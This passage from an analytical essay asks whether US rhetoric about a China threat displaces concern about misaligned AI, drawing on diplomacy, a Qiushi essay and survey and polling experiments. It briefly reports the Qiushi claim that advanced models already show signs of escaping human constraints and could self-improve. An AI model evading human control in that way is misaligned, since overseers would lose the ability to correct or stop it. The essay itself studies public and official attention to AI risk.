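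Rivalry therefore did not prevent cooperation, but the results so far are modest. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who will staff the warning channel or what will happen after an alert. An agreement to involve humans in military decisions is hard to verify and may not require either side to change anything. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the leaders did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American limits on AI chips could strain relations again.

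The rivalry seems to have limited how far Washington would go. When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a longer version of the report on Bessent's speech. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI in Shenzhen, while Xi called for coordination on safety. The year was also a favorable time for talks because both governments wanted to protect their trade truce, but cooperation might not survive a crisis over Taiwan.

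Concern about losing control of AI has appeared close to the center of Chinese politics. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also said AI might rapidly improve itself in an intelligence explosion that could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

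Qiushi's readers are largely party officials, so the essay is harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda than the reports calling Volt Typhoon an American invention. The essay does not commit the government to anything, and fear of losing control could lead Beijing either to slow down or to try to build a controllable system first. Still, the party's own journal has published an essay that treats misalignment as a serious problem, which is evidence against American officials' claims that China will never do so.

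On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which countries would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. He plans to pursue it in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Eleven days before the proposal, Trump had used a visit to Shenzhen to reject global rules. The US response will test the critics' claim that rivalry with China blocks cooperation. If the United States refuses to join and cites its lead over China, that will support the claim better than anything that happened in 2026, while joining would count against it.

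### A CISA warning and a company's advertisement

A company and a civilian agency may cite China for different purposes. OpenAI's 30-odd mentions of China supported requests that would benefit OpenAI. CISA also gains when Congress worries about China, because Congress funds it, but most of what it has asked for in its warnings benefits network owners. Considering each request without the mention of China separates the two quite well. A utility should still replace an old router if nobody mentions China, but a request to loosen copyright rules would lose its national security argument.

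The audiences differ too. CISA writes its advisories mainly for network administrators, who can compare the technical details with their own records. A company's advertisement is for voters and legislators, who usually can't check whether a testing requirement would let China take the lead.

Neither CISA nor a company can control how others reuse the message. Rosenberg describes how President Truman, seeking aid for Greece and Turkey in 1947, warned Americans about communism around the world. His opponents then used the same reasoning to demand aid for the Chinese Nationalists, who were losing a civil war to the Communists. Truman thought this aid would be "pouring money down a rat hole", but he approved it in 1948 to save his plans for Europe.

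When CISA warns about China, people with other aims can repeat the warning to borrow the agency's technical credibility. Rosenberg advises officials to describe the threat "as accurately and narrowly as possible" and not to attach it to unrelated goals. The February 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon came close to that standard. It would be hard to cite against a law on AI testing, because hacked water utilities have little obvious connection to such a law. The September 2026 advisory is much easier to reuse, because it warns of a threat to American technological leadership, as do companies that oppose regulation.

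## What surveys show about China and concern over AI risk

Several surveys and experiments partly test whether warnings about China make people worry less about misaligned AI, but none of them tests it fully. They provide little evidence that worry about one reduces worry about the other among the public. They tell us much less about officials, who can worry about both dangers but may have enough staff to work on only one.

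### What a test would need

Researchers would have to choose at random who reads about the Chinese threat before asking about misalignment, because people who already fear China differ from people who don't. They may be older, for example, or more often Republican. If an ordinary poll found that they worry less about misalignment, their age or party could be the reason. With random assignment, people who read the message and people who don't should be alike in other respects.

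The size of the effect is the difference in concern between the two groups. If 60 percent of the people who read nothing about China are very worried about misalignment, compared with 52 percent of those who read about Chinese hackers, the message lowered the share who are very worried by 8 percentage points.

A good experiment would also include a group that reads about criminal hackers, to show whether the effect comes from mentioning China or from any frightening story. It would ask specifically about misalignment, since someone who says she is worried about AI may be thinking of her job. It would also need many participants, because with 500 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the researchers could easily miss an effect of 3 points.

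### An early experiment on the arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment that had some of these features. In June 2018 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them, with funding from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for weapons, surveillance and other purposes. About a quarter of the participants, the control group, read nothing more. The others each read one of three messages:

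- **Staying ahead:** Some military and technology leaders want the United States to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A leaked government memo compares China's program to the Manhattan Project.
- **Risk of war:** The two countries may rush to use military AI that they cannot fully understand or control. Elon Musk warns that this competition is the most likely cause of a third world war.
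- **Common humanity:** This message repeats the warning about uncontrolled military AI, but quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or could serve "the good of the world".

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

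The answers to the two statements had a correlation of only −0.05, so a person's view on military investment barely predicted their view on cooperation. Many people wanted both, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of falling behind stops people from supporting caution.

The message about staying ahead had little effect. About 48 percent of its readers agreed with more military investment, compared with 49 percent of the control group, and their support for cooperation was less than three points lower. But the control group had also just read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measures the effect of adding an argument for winning the race, not the effect of hearing about the race itself.

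Only the message about the risk of war clearly changed people's views. Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". That figure is easy to misread, but their tables give the full range of answers.

| The US should invest more in military AI | Control group | Read about the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 23.4% | 18.3% |
| Somewhat agree | 26.0% | 27.9% |
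| Neither agree nor disagree | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Somewhat disagree | 8.9% | 12.9% |
| Strongly disagree | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Don't know | 13.3% | 12.5% |

The 27 percent is probably a relative change in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored each answer from 2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement. Without the people who didn't know, the average falls from 0.62 to 0.43, or by about 30 percent, so the 27 percent probably comes from a slightly different calculation. It can't be the fall in the share who agreed, which was about 3 points, from 49.4 to 46.1 percent. The shift was modest, with fewer people agreeing strongly and more disagreeing.

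This finding may also be less reliable than it looks. The common humanity message contained the same warning about uncontrolled military AI, yet 49.7 percent of its readers agreed with more investment, almost the same share as in the control group. The difference may be due to Musk's mention of a world war or to chance.

In a separate part of their survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked about something close to misalignment. Of those asked about "value alignment", or making AI's goals fit human values, 56 percent said it was very important for governments and companies to manage. The same share said so about a US-China arms race. But Zhang and Dafoe did not use the alignment question to measure the effect of the messages, so their experiment can't show whether any message displaced concern about misalignment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's web version of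 their chapter on the race, reports that Americans considered value alignment the most likely of five AI problems for the two countries to cooperate on, giving cooperation an average chance of 48 percent.

### Polls on safety and the race

That survey was done more than four years before ChatGPT, and Americans have since heard much more about both AI and Chinese competition. They still appear to want safety rules when a poll mentions China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less favorable to regulation than Democrats, but more of them supported it than opposed it.

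Swartz, who works for Change Research, names no outside sponsor. The company had found much the same in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive. Most wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress, but most were not willing to give up safety rules to do so.

These results count against the claim that any mention of China ends the public's interest in safety, but they don't show whether mentioning China reduces that interest. To measure that, Change Research would have to ask a randomly chosen half of its voters about stricter rules without mentioning China, and Swartz reports no such comparison. Voters who want "stricter rules" could also be thinking of rules about privacy or jobs, and may never have heard of misalignment.

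Wording makes a large difference in these polls. TIME reported a June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans in which 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, sponsored the survey. Respondents were told that the careful approach would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China had a reason to choose it too. The poll is decent evidence that a security argument can win support for caution, but it provides little evidence of how people would choose if the danger came from the AI itself.

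The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants copyright protection from AI companies, also had a stake in the results of the poll it sponsored. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more Americans in the poll supported limits on AI than thought it important to lead China in technology. This agrees with the other polls, though the coalition would have been less likely to publicize the opposite result.

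When pollsters ask about AI leadership without mentioning safety, many Americans say it is important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June survey of 3,488 adults. In that survey, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54 percent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The difference by age was larger, with 26 percent of adults under 30 choosing one of those answers, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and older.

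An earlier RAND survey seems to show much stronger feelings than Pew's, but the two may well have found the same opinion and used different cutoffs. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND, a research organization, paid for the work from its own income and donations. A 6 is barely above the middle of the scale and hardly means "crucial". Pew's figure would have been 77 percent if it had included people who answered "somewhat".

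RAND also found that people who knew more about AI were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. It concluded that this worry comes from how people see China in general. If that is right, warnings about Chinese hackers in American water systems, such as CISA's Volt Typhoon advisories, could affect what people think about the AI race even without mentioning AI. RAND did not test this.

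Many Americans also appear to be wrong about which country leads in AI. Pew found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced and 12 percent thought the United States was, while a third were not sure. Yet Chinese models have generally trailed American ones by several months. When a politician says the country must hurry to catch up, many listeners will already believe it is behind.

### Views in other countries

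People in other countries also favor safety when they choose between possible rules. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. They randomly varied whether the proposals aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. This let them measure how much each feature mattered.

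A proposal's aim mattered most, with people choosing proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as those for the other two features. The preference for safety was among the strongest in the US and weaker in China, where the sample was too small to rule out chance. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Citizens of the two leading AI powers may therefore be less interested than others in an international agreement.

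Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment, but they varied the proposals rather than what people had read about China. They also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war. People could choose safety in all three because they worried about unemployment, police surveillance and civilian deaths, without thinking about AI acting on its own.

In a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly or somewhat more supportive of its military use. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), who commissioned the survey from the polling company Ipsos for *Beyond Killer Robots*, had expected the opposite. The survey covered six military uses, from helping with decisions that involve no force to killing without human control. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. Weapons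 that kill without human control were the least popular use in every country.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary. Someone who thinks AI could be a terrible weapon may want her own country to have it before its rivals do. This differs from crowding out because her concern about AI remains and becomes a reason to race. But the survey shows only that people who see AI as risky also tend to support military AI. Jungherr and colleagues did not test whether changing people's views of the risks would change their support.

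### Whether one danger of AI distracts from another

The best experiments on whether one worry about AI crowds out another are about extinction and present harms rather than China. Critics of the AI safety movement have long complained that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

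Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about either catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how serious they would be.

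In one experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the rating for present harms by 0.18 points, the opposite of what would happen if concern about catastrophe crowded out concern about present harms. In another experiment, people shown the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for multiple comparisons, and it did not reappear when they repeated the test with 4,800 new participants.

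Hoes and Gilardi concluded that one fear about AI does not consistently weaken the other, and their evidence supports that. But an alarming headline about one AI risk may simply remind people of the other. People may respond differently to a headline about Chinese hackers, which directs their attention to a foreign government. The same design would still suit this question well, since a researcher could replace the headlines about catastrophe with headlines about Volt Typhoon and ask about misalignment afterward.

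| Study | Did people read about China at random? | Did it measure the effect on concern about misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | Partly; everyone read about the race, and only the added message varied | No; they asked about alignment separately |
| Swartz | No random comparison reported | No; the question was about stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center | No | No; the question was about US leadership |
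| Lundgren and Tallberg | No; the proposed rules varied | No; they asked about AI's risks in general |
| Jungherr and colleagues | No | No; they asked about AI's risks in general |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No; the headlines were about AI | Partly; they measured concern about catastrophic AI |

### The finite pool of worry

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis in psychology is that people can worry only so much, so someone who becomes more afraid of one threat will become less afraid of others. The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to test it, because a huge new worry arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to people's opinions about older ones such as climate change.

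*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, during a lockdown. On three of four measures, they thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, the danger to themselves and their families, the average rating fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

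People still worried about the climate during the pandemic's first months, but they talked about it much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in those months.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The paper concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

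Even a war may not make people less concerned about other threats. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had completely changed their lives, about 56 percent were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 percent of those it had affected least. The war may have made people more alert to other dangers, or anxious people may have rated both the war's effect on them and their concern about the weather highly. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

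Concern about misaligned AI may be easier to displace than concern about climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020, after years of news coverage and protest, climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's worries. Most people have known about misaligned AI for a much shorter time, if at all, and newer opinions tend to be less stable.

Support for a policy can also weaken while concern remains. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a large European experiment in which people who read about climate change together with COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policy less than people who read about climate change alone. Among participants who read about none of these topics, about 28 percent supported taxes on fossil fuels. Reading a sentence about the climate crisis raised support to around 40 percent, and adding Russia or COVID-19 lowered it to about 30 percent.

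Mentioning Russia canceled most of the support for fuel taxes that the climate message had gained, but it did not push support below its starting level. Something similar could happen when an AI safety group tells a voter about misalignment just after she has read about Chinese hackers. She might be as concerned as ever and still not be persuaded to support a new law. But even this evidence is mixed, since Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite a German experiment in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

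### Public worry and official attention

Public opinion can't settle whether the China threat crowds out work on misalignment, because much of that work depends on officials. A CISA analyst can worry about both Volt Typhoon and misaligned AI, but the hours she spends on one aren't available for the other. Congressional committees also have limited days for hearings, and agencies have limited budgets. Sisco and colleagues found a limited pool of attention but not a limited pool of worry, and institutions' time and money are more like attention.

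*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Officials' views may also differ from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did. Senior officials and their advisers tend to come from this group. The American government has also emphasized innovation even though most Americans in the survey preferred safety, so public concern does not necessarily lead to cautious policy.

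Transformer says the story of an AI race with China is already "crowding out meaningful policy" in Washington. Testing that claim would require records of what officials did. A researcher could sort every congressional hearing on AI by whether it dealt mainly with China, misalignment, both or something else, and do the same with agency budgets and staff hours. The count of China bills that Rosenberg cites is a start, but it shows only that attention to China grew, not that other subjects lost attention as a result.

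The total number of hearings matters as much as the share on each topic. If a committee goes from two hearings on misalignment out of four to three out of twelve, the share falls from half to a quarter, but the committee holds more hearings on misalignment than before. Fear of China could produce this result by persuading Congress to hold more AI hearings of every kind. That fear would be crowding out misalignment if the number of hearings on misalignment fell, or grew more slowly than it would have otherwise.

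A researcher might test for the second possibility by comparing committees that heard a lot about China with similar ones that did not, or by looking at what happened before and after a major warning. The September 2026 advisory would be a poor choice of warning because any effect it had on official attention would be hard to separate from that of the summer's AI incidents.
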